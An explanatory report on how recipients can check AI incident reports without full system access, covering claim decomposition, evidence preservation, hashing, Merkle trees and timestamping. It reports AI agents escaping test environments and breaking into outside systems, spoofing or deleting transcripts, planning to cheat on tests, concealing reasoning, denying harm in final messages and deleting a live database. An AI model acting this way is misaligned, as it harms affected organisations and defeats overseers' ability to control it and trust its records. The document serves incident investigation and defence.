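# Verifying Claims in AI Incident Reports Without Full Access to Systems or Records

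## Incident reports and what their recipients cannot see

An AI incident report is a written account of an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. The *reporter*, who writes and sends it, is usually the company that built or ran the system, and sometimes a government. The *recipient* is a regulator, another government, an international body or an organisation affected by the incident, and was not there when it happened. Verifying a report means working out which of its statements to believe without access to the model, the source code or the complete logs. Often the reporter first sends a *notification* that an incident has occurred, before anyone knows its cause.

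Laws differ on what counts as an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the EU AI Act mostly covers harm that has already happened, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, which regulates developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models, also covers a model that uses deception to evade its developer's monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt.

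The contents vary just as much. Counsel Stack's published text of SB 53 requires a report to include four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to report much more. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, lists these contents as the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and an analysis of the root cause, with a first report due within 2 to 15 days.

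Few companies will know a root cause after two days. Sidhu and colleagues therefore propose a template in which the reporter marks dates, numbers of people affected and economic damage as known, estimated or unknown. These labels are very useful to a recipient, because a wrong figure marked as an estimate is not the same as a false statement.

In California, incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In the EU, national authorities are to receive the reports on high-risk systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

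### Why the evidence stays with the reporter

What arrives is a description. The evidence behind it normally stays where it was, for reasons that are mostly respectable.

Personal data is the most common reason for withholding records. Many incidents involve *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. An agent's activity log contains all its inputs and outputs, including the user's prompts, the web pages it opened, the text it generated while planning and the actions it took. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends dividing this material. The incident report would include a redacted log, the exact model and system version, harmless runtime settings and basic facts about the tools. The developer would keep the full logs, the training details and the record of changes, and show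 them to investigators on request. Replacing names with pseudonyms would not make the full logs safe to circulate because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, attackers can still recover sensitive information from pseudonymized data.

Security is another reason for leaving details out of a report. EchoLeak, a flaw in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions in it. Ezell and colleagues observe that the public advisories described what happened but left out the details that would pinpoint how and why the agent complied. The omission is understandable, because those details would help other attackers. But nobody outside Microsoft could judge from the advisories alone whether the repair was adequate. An investigator assessing the repair would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning text and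 documentation of the defences before and after the patch.

Theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, is even more serious, because anyone who copies them has the model. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue for giving outsiders more access, but they also list model theft, manipulation and data exfiltration among the dangers of remote evaluation, and include states among the possible attackers.

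Weights, training data and code are trade secrets too. Under SB 53, officials must consider the risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security before they pass a report on, even to other parts of government. When the reporter is a state, secrecy law may make it a crime for an official to share, for example, a military system's logs, and a foreign recipient has no power to order their disclosure.

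An honest redaction and a self-serving one look the same to the recipient, and Ezell and colleagues remark that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. Some proposals fall between full disclosure and none. Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators on-site access to the model after severe incidents, and Tlaie and Farrell suggest secure enclaves (sealed-off computing environments) backed by confidentiality agreements. Both require time and the reporter's cooperation, which a recipient who has just received a notification may not have.

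### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

What an investigator can establish depends on how much of this material they can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, sort investigations by that access. With *black-box access*, the investigator has only inputs, outputs and other externally visible behaviour, such as timing. *Grey-box access* adds the records of the deployment: logs, the prompts in force, the configuration, the tools an agent called and the documents it could look up. *White-box access* adds the model itself, meaning its weights, its training data and the process that produced them. Real cases may not fit these levels neatly, since an investigator may have logs without prompts, or weights without training data. The terms also vary between papers. Tlaie and Farrell use "grey-box" for an evaluator who sees part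 of a model's internals, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun's grey-box investigator sees none of them.

In the running example, which is invented but plausible, a financial advisory firm deploys an AI assistant built on another company's model. The assistant has standing instructions, a store of documents to consult, the customers' histories, and a tool that executes transactions once certain policy checks pass. Over several weeks it steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and then an unauthorised transaction goes through. Someone may have poisoned the examples used to fine-tune the model (to adapt it after its main training), corrupted an entry in the document store, or slipped hostile instructions into a prompt. A model update or a weak authorisation check could also explain what happened.

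The model provider has white-box access and traces the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples with high confidence. The advisory firm has grey-box access and compares prompts, documents, tool calls and policy logs. It finds that the suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured. From this, the firm can draw a medium-confidence conclusion about the deployment, but it has no direct evidence about the model.

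The regulator starts with the harmful outputs and whatever the firm chooses to share. It can show that the harmful behaviour is systematic by probing a surrogate, a stand-in that imitates the original model. But it cannot tell whether the fault was in the model or in the input, and it learns during the investigation that the provider has already updated the model. It has low confidence in its conclusion.

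These grades are illustrative rather than measured. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that nobody has evaluated their workflow on a body of real investigations, and they caution that even white-box techniques yield indicators, not automatic proof of a cause.

In the example, the firm then files an incident report and grades the poisoned training data as a high-confidence finding, based on the provider's analysis. The provider could justify that grade because it had examined the weights and training data, but a regulator reading the report has examined neither. To the regulator, even a finding graded high-confidence is a statement by an interested party, though it may well be right.

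Evidence about an incident disappears over time, starting with the evidence closest to the event. The contents of the processor's memory go first, followed by the exact text in the model's context, unless that text was stored at the time. Weights and training data last much longer, but the provider holds them, so the evidence that could best explain the cause is often the hardest for the people first affected to obtain. Logs fall in between and last as long as company policy allows. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers terms under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. The EU code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the text that appears under the Future of Life Institute's name, warns that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented"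 before the company even knows of the incident. A reporter who says the requested records no longer exist may therefore be telling the truth.

### Authenticity, integrity, completeness and truth

Recipients who do get some records, such as a log extract and a timeline, should ask four separate questions about them, and can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. *Authenticity* is about who made the record, *integrity* is about whether it has changed since a stated moment, *completeness* is about whether anything relevant is missing from the set, and *truth* is about whether things happened as the record describes.

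Any of these can fail while the others hold. A forged log may contain accurate times, and an untouched log may contain wrong ones because the server's clock was off. Records can also be incomplete without any deceit if the software never captured the event. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

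A *hash* helps with integrity. It is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a very different one. With a sound modern method, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Suppose a company computes the hash of a log on Monday, gives the hash to a regulator, and hands over the log itself a month later. The regulator computes the hash again, and if it matches the first one, the log has not changed since Monday. The test cannot detect changes made before Monday. It also offers little assurance if the company kept the original hash to itself, since whoever edits the file can compute a new one.

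A *digital signature* ties a file to a signer, who holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the secret key with the file to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from that secret key and belongs to exactly that file. A valid signature is therefore evidence of both authenticity and integrity. It reliably identifies the signer only if no one else has copied the secret key and the recipient got the public key from a trustworthy source. It does not show that the file's contents are true, because a signer can sign a false statement.

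Hashing and signing are suited to data that does not change, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend them for weights and datasets. A document store or an agent's memory keeps changing, so the investigator has to copy it at a known time and hash the copy. That hash cannot show what the store or memory contained an hour earlier.

A report's authenticity and integrity do not guarantee that it is complete, as a case involving the robotaxi company Cruise shows. In October 2023, one of its driverless cars in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, then dragged her about 20 feet, Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise filed a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, as federal rules required. Prosecutors said the company left out the dragging, and employees later provided video that showed it, according to The Bulletin's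 *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe*. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

The report came from Cruise, and the charge concerned what the company had submitted, not a later alteration. If Cruise had signed the file and deposited a hash that day, both checks would have passed. But the report was incomplete on the most important point, and it took a different record, the video, to show this. A reader who relied on the report would have misunderstood the crash.

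### Who may have distorted the record

In the Cruise case the reporter itself distorted the account, which is the possibility most people think of first. A reporter writes the summary, chooses the extracts and holds the signing key, so its signature doesn't protect recipients from its own distortions. With AI, the reporter also has an excuse that older technologies did not provide, because the same prompt may produce different behaviour on a second run. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that this can give the reporter plausible deniability when an investigator tries to reproduce the harm.

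An intruder may also have altered the records. Anyone who breaks into a system has a motive to remove the traces, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect attackers to go further with AI systems, by planting backdoors that evade inspection, poisoning training data in ways that are hard to attribute, or configuring logging so that it never captures useful traces. An honest reporter could then pass on a doctored log, and even sign it.

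Unlike in other fields, the system involved in an AI incident may itself tamper with the records. The EU code, in the version published by the Future of Life Institute, lists AI models as a possible source of insider threats, along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies. An agent can also damage records without hostile intent. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable, and such an agent can wreck a log file in the same way. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and an agent able to break into another company's systems may also be able to reach its own logs.

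Even an exact log of the text a model generates while working through a task may not show why the model acted as it did. Investigators value this text with some justification, since in one evaluation of an OpenAI agent it explicitly stated a plan to cheat by skipping tests. But Ezell and colleagues caution that such text does not always match the process that produced the model's actions. They also cite a finding that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to conceal the behaviour.

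The value of a hash or signature to a recipient depends on who could write to the record before it was hashed or signed. If a company hashes its logs the morning after an incident, the hash protects against later edits, but not against any that an intruder or the AI system made overnight.

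## Splitting a report into claims that can be checked

A notification usually arrives as a few sentences of prose, and a single sentence can mix true statements with false ones. In a constructed example, the government of State A writes to the government of State B:

> Between 3 and 5 March, a developer's AI agents left a test environment. Forty agents took part. They reached three systems in State B and were stopped within 36 hours. They reached no other system, and no model weights left. The cause was a misconfigured package proxy. The developer has preserved 10,000 log records.

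A package proxy is a server that lets computers on a closed network download software without giving them access to the rest of the internet. If someone sets it up wrongly, those computers may be able to reach the rest of the internet through it.

State B has to break this notification into *claims*, statements that can be true or false on their own, and check them one at a time. The number of agents could be wrong even if the account of the three systems is right, and the evidence for each is in a different place.

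Several of these claims are vague on their own. "Reached" could mean that an agent sent a request to a system, logged in to it or took data from it, and the count can vary greatly depending on which is meant. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model that got onto the open internet during a test, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. A reporter could honestly write that the model reached roughly 9,000 targets or that it reached one. In another of the three incidents, a malicious software package that the model had published ran on 15 systems, and Anthropic counted one breached organisation.

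"Within 36 hours" has no stated starting point. If the 36 hours began when the first agent left, and agents were still leaving on 5 March, then the first departure cannot have come before noon on 3 March. If they began when somebody noticed, the agents may have been loose for much longer. Or perhaps all forty left at once and the developer only knows that it happened sometime in those three days. State B can raise these questions without seeing any logs. Sidhu and colleagues point out a similar ambiguity in the European Commission's template, which has a field for an "end date" but does not specify whether this means the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

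A reported count also includes two claims, that the recorded events happened and that none were left out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) takes this distinction from auditing standards, which call the first claim occurrence and the second completeness. For example, "Forty agents took part" means that these forty did and that no others did. Investigators can settle the first claim fairly easily with launch records, but the second is much harder because they have to show that no other agent took part.

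Zhao proposes that a claim about an agent is ready for checking only when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. In Zhao's invented example, a firm says that "a person approves every external email". The checkable version covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, and only version 3 of one policy. Claims often have to be narrowed like this before they can be checked.

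State A's claims are mostly about facts, so they need no policy, but the other elements still apply. "No other system was reached" might become "From the start of 3 March until the shutdown, no agent from the test connected to any computer outside the developer's network, in any country, except the three named systems." Before State B sees any records, it should agree on the wording and the rule with State A, so that neither government can choose a test to suit the result.

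| Kind of claim | In the constructed notification | What would support it | What would contradict it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence and time | Agents left the test environment between 3 and 5 March | Outgoing connections at the developer that match arrivals in State B, minute for minute | An arrival before 3 March that records tie to the test | The developer, its internet provider, the operators of the three systems |
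| Identity of the model | The agents were the developer's | Run records that name the model and version, matched to the traffic | Records that tie the traffic to somebody else's model | The developer, and the cloud company if it rents machines |
| Number | Forty took part | Launch records for the whole test, reconciled with sessions in outside logs | A forty-first agent in any authenticated record | The developer, the cloud company |
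| Scope | They reached three systems in State B | Access logs from each of the three | A complete access log from one of them with no contact in it | The operators of the three systems |
| Absence | No other system was reached | Outside records that would have shown any further connection | One authenticated connection to a fourth system | The internet provider, and operators whom nobody has yet identified |
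| Absence | No model weights left | Outside records of every route by which the weights could leave | A copy of the weights found elsewhere | The developer, its internet provider, whoever has the copy |
| Cause | A misconfigured package proxy | The proxy's settings on 3 March, and a rebuilt test in which agents get out only with those settings | Settings that blocked the traffic, or proof of another way out | The developer |
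| Remedy | The agents were stopped within 36 hours | Shutdown records, with no later activity in State B | Activity by the same agents after the stated end | The developer, the operators of the three systems |
| Preservation | 10,000 log records still exist | A count of the records, and a hash of them in outside hands | Fewer records than stated | The developer, and State A if it took a copy |

State A itself hardly appears in the last column. It is passing on what the developer told it, and may have checked very little.

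For the same reason, State B should be careful with schemes that grade evidence by its source. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a comparison of agent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, puts attributable evidence from a party to the incident in its top grade, above press reports and far above unverified inference. This grading keeps out rumours, but it would put every line of State A's notification in the top grade. The paper acknowledges that participants wrote much of the public record and does not claim that its own conclusions are forensically independent. It also warns of "source laundering", where readers assume that a respectable source cited beside a paragraph supports every sentence in it. The 10,000 log records could make the whole notification seem supported in this way, even if they contain a great deal about the proxy and nothing about the weights.

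The model's identity may be the hardest fact to confirm from outside. State A's text contains no model name or version, and even an investigator with deployment logs would struggle to establish them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list proof of which model version ran as one of the things missing at that level of access. An agent's own account is a poor substitute for such proof. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran agents through rebuilt versions of reported incidents and compared the agents' final messages with what had happened. One model's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

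Wang and colleagues built these reconstructions, under the name ROGUE-AI, to test claims about causes. Logs can show that the agents went through the proxy, but not whether they would have stayed inside had the proxy worked. So the researchers build each incident twice, once with the hazard that the report blames and once without it, and run the same model many times in both. The estimated effect is the difference between two probabilities:

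Pr(harm, with the hazard in place) − Pr(harm, with the hazard removed)

In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, and the report blamed a development setup that shared this database with the live site. When this setup was reconstructed, current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions. In the control, where the tests used a temporary database, the live data remained intact in all 15 sessions. A similar experiment with State A's proxy could show that the misconfiguration lets agents out, though not that it did so in March. A failed experiment would prove little, because reports can omit relevant details. Of 51 reconstructions that at first did not reproduce the harm, 11 needed a product detail that the report had omitted.

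### Contradiction needs less evidence than support

In Zhao's case, the firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it, and a separate authorisation server records the approvals. On 6 March the mail gateway logged the delivery of one such email, but the server has no approval for it. That email contradicts the claim about all of March, even if most other records are lost. To support the claim, an investigator would have to match every such email sent in March to an approval and have good reason to think the list of emails is complete.

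Zhao states the first half of this asymmetry as Proposition 1. It rests on three premises: the firm and its agent may omit actions from their own log but never invent any; independent writers, such as the gateway, record accurately and are outside the firm's control; and the approval log is complete for the period. Any history that fits the records and these premises includes the email but not the approval, so the claim is false.

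Corollary 1, the other half, covers the case where a forbidden action could be added to any history without changing the independent records that the checker reads. In that case, no sound rule (one that never gives a wrong verdict) can answer "supported". If a forbidden action is added to a history in which the claim holds, and the firm leaves it out of its log, the claim becomes false. But the checker reads the same records as before, so it must give the same answer. The only safe answer is "undetermined", or "undecidable" in Zhao's wording. Zhao also proves that signing the firm's log does not help.

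State A's claim that no other system was reached fits this scheme if one treats it as a rule that the agents connected only to the three systems. This claim is even easier to contradict than the one in the email case, because one authenticated record of a connection to any other system is enough. In the email case, the checker needed a complete approval log because the violation was a missing approval.

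But authentication can fail. Zhao's gateway shows four emails where the agent's log has three, and since people may use the same account, nobody can tell whether the agent sent the fourth. Similarly, if a university in State B finds a login from the developer's network on 4 March, an employee might have made it. The university would need something that ties the login to the test, such as a password the agents had stolen from one of the three systems.

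The premises are harder to rely on in an incident than in an audit. Agents that have broken into a server may control it and may have edited its log. An agent or intruder able to write to the developer's log could also insert false entries, so an entry there about a fourth system would need a matching record on that system.

Supporting the claim is much harder. If State B reads only the developer's 10,000 records, Corollary 1 applies, because the agents could have entered a hospital's server without leaving a trace in those records. The logs of the three named systems wouldn't show the intrusion either if the agents went straight from the developer's network to the hospital. The internet provider's connection records would show such a direct visit if they covered the whole period and every line out of the building. But they would miss an agent that reached the hospital through one of the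 three systems, so State B would also need those systems' records of outgoing connections. Zhao warns that independent records are necessary but may not be sufficient. Zhao's example of what else may be needed is a gateway that no action can bypass, and the developer thought it had something similar until 3 March.

The claim about the weights is a little easier to check because weights are very large files. If the provider's traffic totals are far too small to include them, no complete copy left over that connection.

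Zhao's standard is strict, and a government may reasonably act on less than certainty. Silence from possible victims is some evidence that nothing else happened, but it is weak. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its report, and neither had noticed the break-in.

Anthropic's incidents also show that a count can be incomplete without anyone lying. In its July report, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet, and had identified three incidents. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, rightly asked in a follow-up letter which period, models and types of test those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were no other incidents. Anthropic later explained that its search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. It found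 them, and a fourth incident in them, in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

After the company's 9 September disclosure, Infosecurity Magazine reported that a wider search of 481 million transcripts had found no cases beyond the four. SecurityWeek reported no further cases "of comparable or greater severity", which doesn't rule out less severe ones. A recipient of the incident report should record which of these claims the company itself made.

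### Known, estimated or unknown

The fourth incident changed the earliest date and the list of models involved, as well as the total. It happened in January, whereas the July report had dated the earliest incidents to April, and it involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which was not among the three models in that report. OpenAI's account of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face also grew. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the company's continuing review found four compromised accounts on four other services.

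First reports will often be wrong in this way, but waiting for certainty would defeat their purpose. The *known*, *estimated* and *unknown* labels that Sidhu and colleagues propose help a recipient interpret later corrections. If State A marks its count of forty agents as estimated and then reports forty-six, it has refined its estimate. If it had marked the count as known, State B should ask how the developer counted and whether it counted the three systems in the same way.

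The template treats causes differently. The reporter first describes what the system did, without explaining it, and then lists "suspected contributing factors" in a separate field, where "unknown" is an option. This caution is sensible because even developers with complete access can be unsure of the cause. Ezell and colleagues recount that after an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that changes which looked beneficial individually "may have played a part" in combination. State A's unqualified claim that "the cause was a misconfigured package proxy" would be easier to believe in a final report than in a first one.

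The template does not apply the labels to claims of absence, which probably need them most. "No other system was reached" could mean that the developer searched everything and found nothing, or that it has not looked yet. State A should at least say which records were searched, and up to what date. A reporter can also abuse the labels by marking everything as estimated, so it helps to ask what each estimate is based on.

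Sidhu and colleagues propose that the receiving body give the first report an identifier, which the reporter then quotes in every follow-up and in the final report. The system would stamp each version with its submission time. With the versions linked, State B can compare them claim by claim, keeping the old entries as well as the new. If the second version omits the sentence about the weights without explanation, the comparison will show the omission. Reporters can make this easier by stating what they changed. Anthropic, for example, added a note dated 3 August to its July report to record a small correction to the name of a test, so readers can see exactly which statement changed.

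The ROGUE-AI study gives some idea of how often published accounts need correcting. Wang and colleagues gathered records of 253 agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and compared each with the most detailed source available, such as a company's analysis, a security advisory or a victim's account. They confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. One of the two was a headline story that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

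So three in ten records needed a correction, but some of the errors may have arisen when AI models compiled the records, and not in the published accounts. Models did both the collecting and the checking, and a person stepped in only where no model could confirm a source. Wang and colleagues measured how well their models agreed when labelling incidents, but they give no error rate for the fact-checking step. "Confirmed" also means only that a record matched its best source, which was often the company involved. The study is better evidence about which entries tend to be wrong, namely numbers, dates and model names. State B can query these on the day the notification arrives.

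## Checking that preserved records have not been changed

State A claims in its notification that the developer has preserved 10,000 log records. If State A lets State B read some of them in June, State B will want to know whether they are the same records that existed in March. A hash can show only that the records haven't changed since someone outside the developer's control received the hash, so the developer needs to start hashing records and sending out the hashes in the first hour after discovery, before anyone knows which records will matter.

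### What to save first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt an older guideline for computers in general to rank nine layers by how soon they disappear, from memory first to training data last.

The top four exist only while the system is running: the AI chips' memory, the full text the model was processing, tool calls and network traffic in transit, and the server's ordinary memory. Recovering the chips' memory usually requires instruments installed before the incident. Investigators can copy server memory with conventional tools, but those tools are still poor at interpreting AI software.

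The middle three are the logs, the document store, and the agents' saved traces and memory. They survive a restart, but normal operation keeps changing or deleting them. The weights are eighth, and the training data and its history are ninth.

Investigators should start with the most volatile evidence they can reach, even if a more durable record would explain more. In the constructed case, the developer should suspend its virtual machines rather than switch them off. Both stop the agents, but switching off also erases the machines' memory. The developer should then turn off automatic log deletion and copy the document stores and the agents' memory, leaving the weights for later.

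State B has its own evidence to save, starting with the logs of the three systems the agents reached. Anyone who can query the model from outside should also keep the transcripts, the times and the version that the service reports. This version label is weak evidence, because a provider can update a model without announcing it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing proof *model version attestation*, a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model, configuration and documents that produced it. Without that link, a hash of the weights taken on 6 March shows which file the developer saved, but not that the agents ran on that file on 3 March.

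### Sealing the records

Once the copies exist, the developer can fix their contents in an afternoon:

1. Move the copies to storage that neither the agents nor the staff involved can write to, and keep a second copy elsewhere.
2. Write a list with one line per file, giving its name, size, number of records and hash, and who exported it, when and with what software.
3. Sign the list.
4. Send a hash of the signed list to an outside timestamping service and keep the reply.
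5. Give State B the same hash, the signature, the number of records and the timestamp.
6. Log every later transfer: who handed over what to whom, when and by what means. The receiver recomputes the hashes before accepting the files.

The hash in step 5 is a *commitment*, because it binds the developer to records that State B has not yet seen. State B's dated copy of the hash is an *anchor*. Depositing the hash reveals nothing about the records' contents, so State A can do it on the first day, even if it then takes months to settle what State B may read. The signature also protects State A, because without it State B could produce a different hash in June and claim that the records had changed.

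The log in step 6 is the *chain of custody*. If the hashes matched when a ministry in State A received the files but do not match when State B receives them, the files were changed between those two checks. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found little work on custody that passes from one organisation to another, as it normally does in an international notification.

Hashes can differ even when nobody has tampered with a record. Software can write the same event in several ways, with the fields in a different order or the time in a different format, and each version has its own hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) recommends defining one exact form for each type of record before hashing it. The developer should also keep the original export, because a fresh export from the same database may not match it byte for byte.

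### Hash chains

A hash of a whole file shows that the file has changed, but not where. A single hash is also awkward for a log that is still growing, since every new entry changes it. *How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) addresses the related problem of how to date digital documents so that nobody can backdate them. One of its solutions is to link the documents by their hashes.

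In a log built this way, each record *i* stores H(record *i* − 1), the hash of the record before it. Suppose somebody edits record 4,000 of State A's 10,000. Its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in record 4,001. To hide the edit, the forger has to update record 4,001, which changes that record's hash too, and so on through all 6,000 later records. This changes the hash of the last record, so anyone who kept the original hash can detect the edit.

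A hash chain can miss tampering with its last record. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a chained log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. The chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the final event, because no later record contained its hash.

So someone else has to hold the latest hash. In *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, Haber and Stornetta state that their scheme depends on certain hash values remaining reliably available. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) recounts that the company Surety, which has used their ideas since 1995, solved this by printing its current hash in the New York Times. A forger would have to replace copies of the newspaper in libraries worldwide.

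### Merkle trees and their proofs

A chain is slow to check because State B would need every link from record 4,000 to the end to confirm that the record belongs to the chain. A *Merkle tree* makes the check much shorter by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the resulting hashes in pairs, until a single hash, the *root*, is left.

Here is a tree of eight records, small enough to work out by hand. It uses a toy rule in place of a real hash function: double the left number, add the right one, and keep the last two digits. The bottom row contains invented hashes of the records.

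| Level | Hashes, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Root | 24 |
| Groups of four | 86, 52 |
| Pairs | 76, 34, 07, 38 |
| Single records | 17, 42, 63, 08, 91, 25, 54, 30 |

The first pair gives 2 × 17 + 42 = 76. The second gives 2 × 63 + 8 = 134, which the rule shortens to 34.

State B has held the root, 24, since March. In June State A shows it the third record and nothing else. State B computes the record's hash, 63, and asks for three more numbers: 08, the neighbour's hash; 76, the other pair in the same half; and 52, the other half of the tree. It then works upwards:

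- 2 × 63 + 08 = 134, so 34
- 2 × 76 + 34 = 186, so 86
- 2 × 86 + 52 = 224, so 24

The result matches the root, so the record was in the set that State A sealed. These three numbers are an *inclusion proof*. If someone had edited the record and changed its hash to 64, the same steps would give 28. State B learns nothing about the contents of the other seven records except their hashes, which is useful when State A can open only selected records.

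The toy rule is easy to cheat, since a record with the hash 13 would also lead to 24. With SHA-256, a common modern hash function, nobody knows how to find such a substitute. Before hashing, real trees also add one prefix to records and a different one to the hashes above them, so nobody can pass off a hash from the middle of the tree as a record.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 14 levels can hold 16,384 records, so a proof for a log of 10,000 needs at most 14 hashes, or 448 bytes at 32 bytes each. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, measured this size in a working log of 10,000 agent actions. Zhang also cites Crosby and Wallach, who designed a tree for growing logs and needed about 3 kilobytes of proof for 80 million events. The saving hardly matters for State A's log, because a plain list of 10,000 hashes takes up 320 kilobytes and State B could keep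 the list. Trees become worthwhile when a log has millions of entries or keeps growing.

When a log grows, a *consistency proof* shows that the new version begins with all the old records, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the developer had sealed the toy log when it had only six records. The root was then 79, the last two digits of 2 × 86 + 07 = 179. After two more records, the developer sends State B the hashes 86, 07 and 38. State B recomputes the old root, 79, from the first two hashes. It then uses all three to compute 2 × 07 + 38 = 52 and 2 × 86 + 52 = 224, which makes the new root 24. Both roots are computed from the same 86 and 07, so the first six records are still there.

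If State A's developer finds another 600 records on 20 March, it should add them after the existing records, even if they describe events on 4 March. Inserting them by date would move the old records, and the consistency proof would fail. For 10,600 records, the proof needs at most 15 hashes.

Browser makers helped bring such trees into wide use through Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates used to verify websites' identities. Site owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling define the tree and both kinds of proof in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, and note that the tree is essentially the one Crosby and Wallach proposed.

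### What a timestamp proves

The developer could date its own list, but State B would have to take its word for the date. A *timestamping authority* is an outside service that vouches for the date. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), also known as RFC 3161, sets out the standard procedure. The developer sends the authority a hash of the list. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it as a *token*. The authority never sees the data, and the token does not name the requester, so the developer's own signature is still needed to show whose list it is.

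A token dated 10:04 on 6 March shows that the list existed by then, but not that the events in it happened, or when. An entry that describes a login at 02:10 on 4 March could be two days old, or somebody could have typed it at 09:55 on 6 March.

A token also helps if the developer's signing key leaks. Suppose the developer discovers in May that the key was stolen and cancels it. If the signature has a token from March, the token shows that nobody forged the developer's list with the stolen key after May.

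The authority's clock has a margin of error, which the token may state. If two tokens are each accurate to one second, State B can tell which came first only if their times are more than two seconds apart, unless the authority guarantees their order. Someone who stole the authority's key could issue backdated tokens, so Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities. They also recommend timestamping old tokens again before the keys used to sign them become too weak. Hash functions can become weak too. Their 2001 text uses SHA-1 and MD5 as examples, and researchers have since found ways to make two different files that have the same hash with either function.

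A public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, can also hold anchors. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared five methods and argue that only this one does not require the parties to agree beforehand on whom to trust. This matters when two companies first meet in a dispute. State A and State B, however, can agree on a timestamping authority before any incident, and State B can hold an anchor itself. The researchers accept that an authority or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler in such cases, and they did not test their system against either. A blockchain anchor would be more useful to a court or a third government that trusts neither state.

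### When the hashes match and the record is still wrong

The most important gap is still the time before the first anchor, which for State A runs from 3 March to the morning of 6 March. Agents do try to alter records. Brömme reports that the investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcripts, and a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls.

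The hashes cannot reveal an edit made in that gap, though it may leave other signs, such as entries that contradict a log the agents could not reach, or skipped numbers. Anchoring records while the system is running shortens the gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a root after every 100 events, so at one event per second an intruder has at most 100 seconds of unanchored history to rewrite. They estimate the fees at $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network that settles on the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. But even frequent anchoring protects only what the system recorded before the break-in, because nobody can trust what a machine writes once an intruder fully controls it. They take this limit from Schneier and Kelsey, who designed secure audit logs in the 1990s. If State A's developer had no earlier anchors, State B should say in its finding that the check covers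 the records only from 10:04 on 6 March onward.

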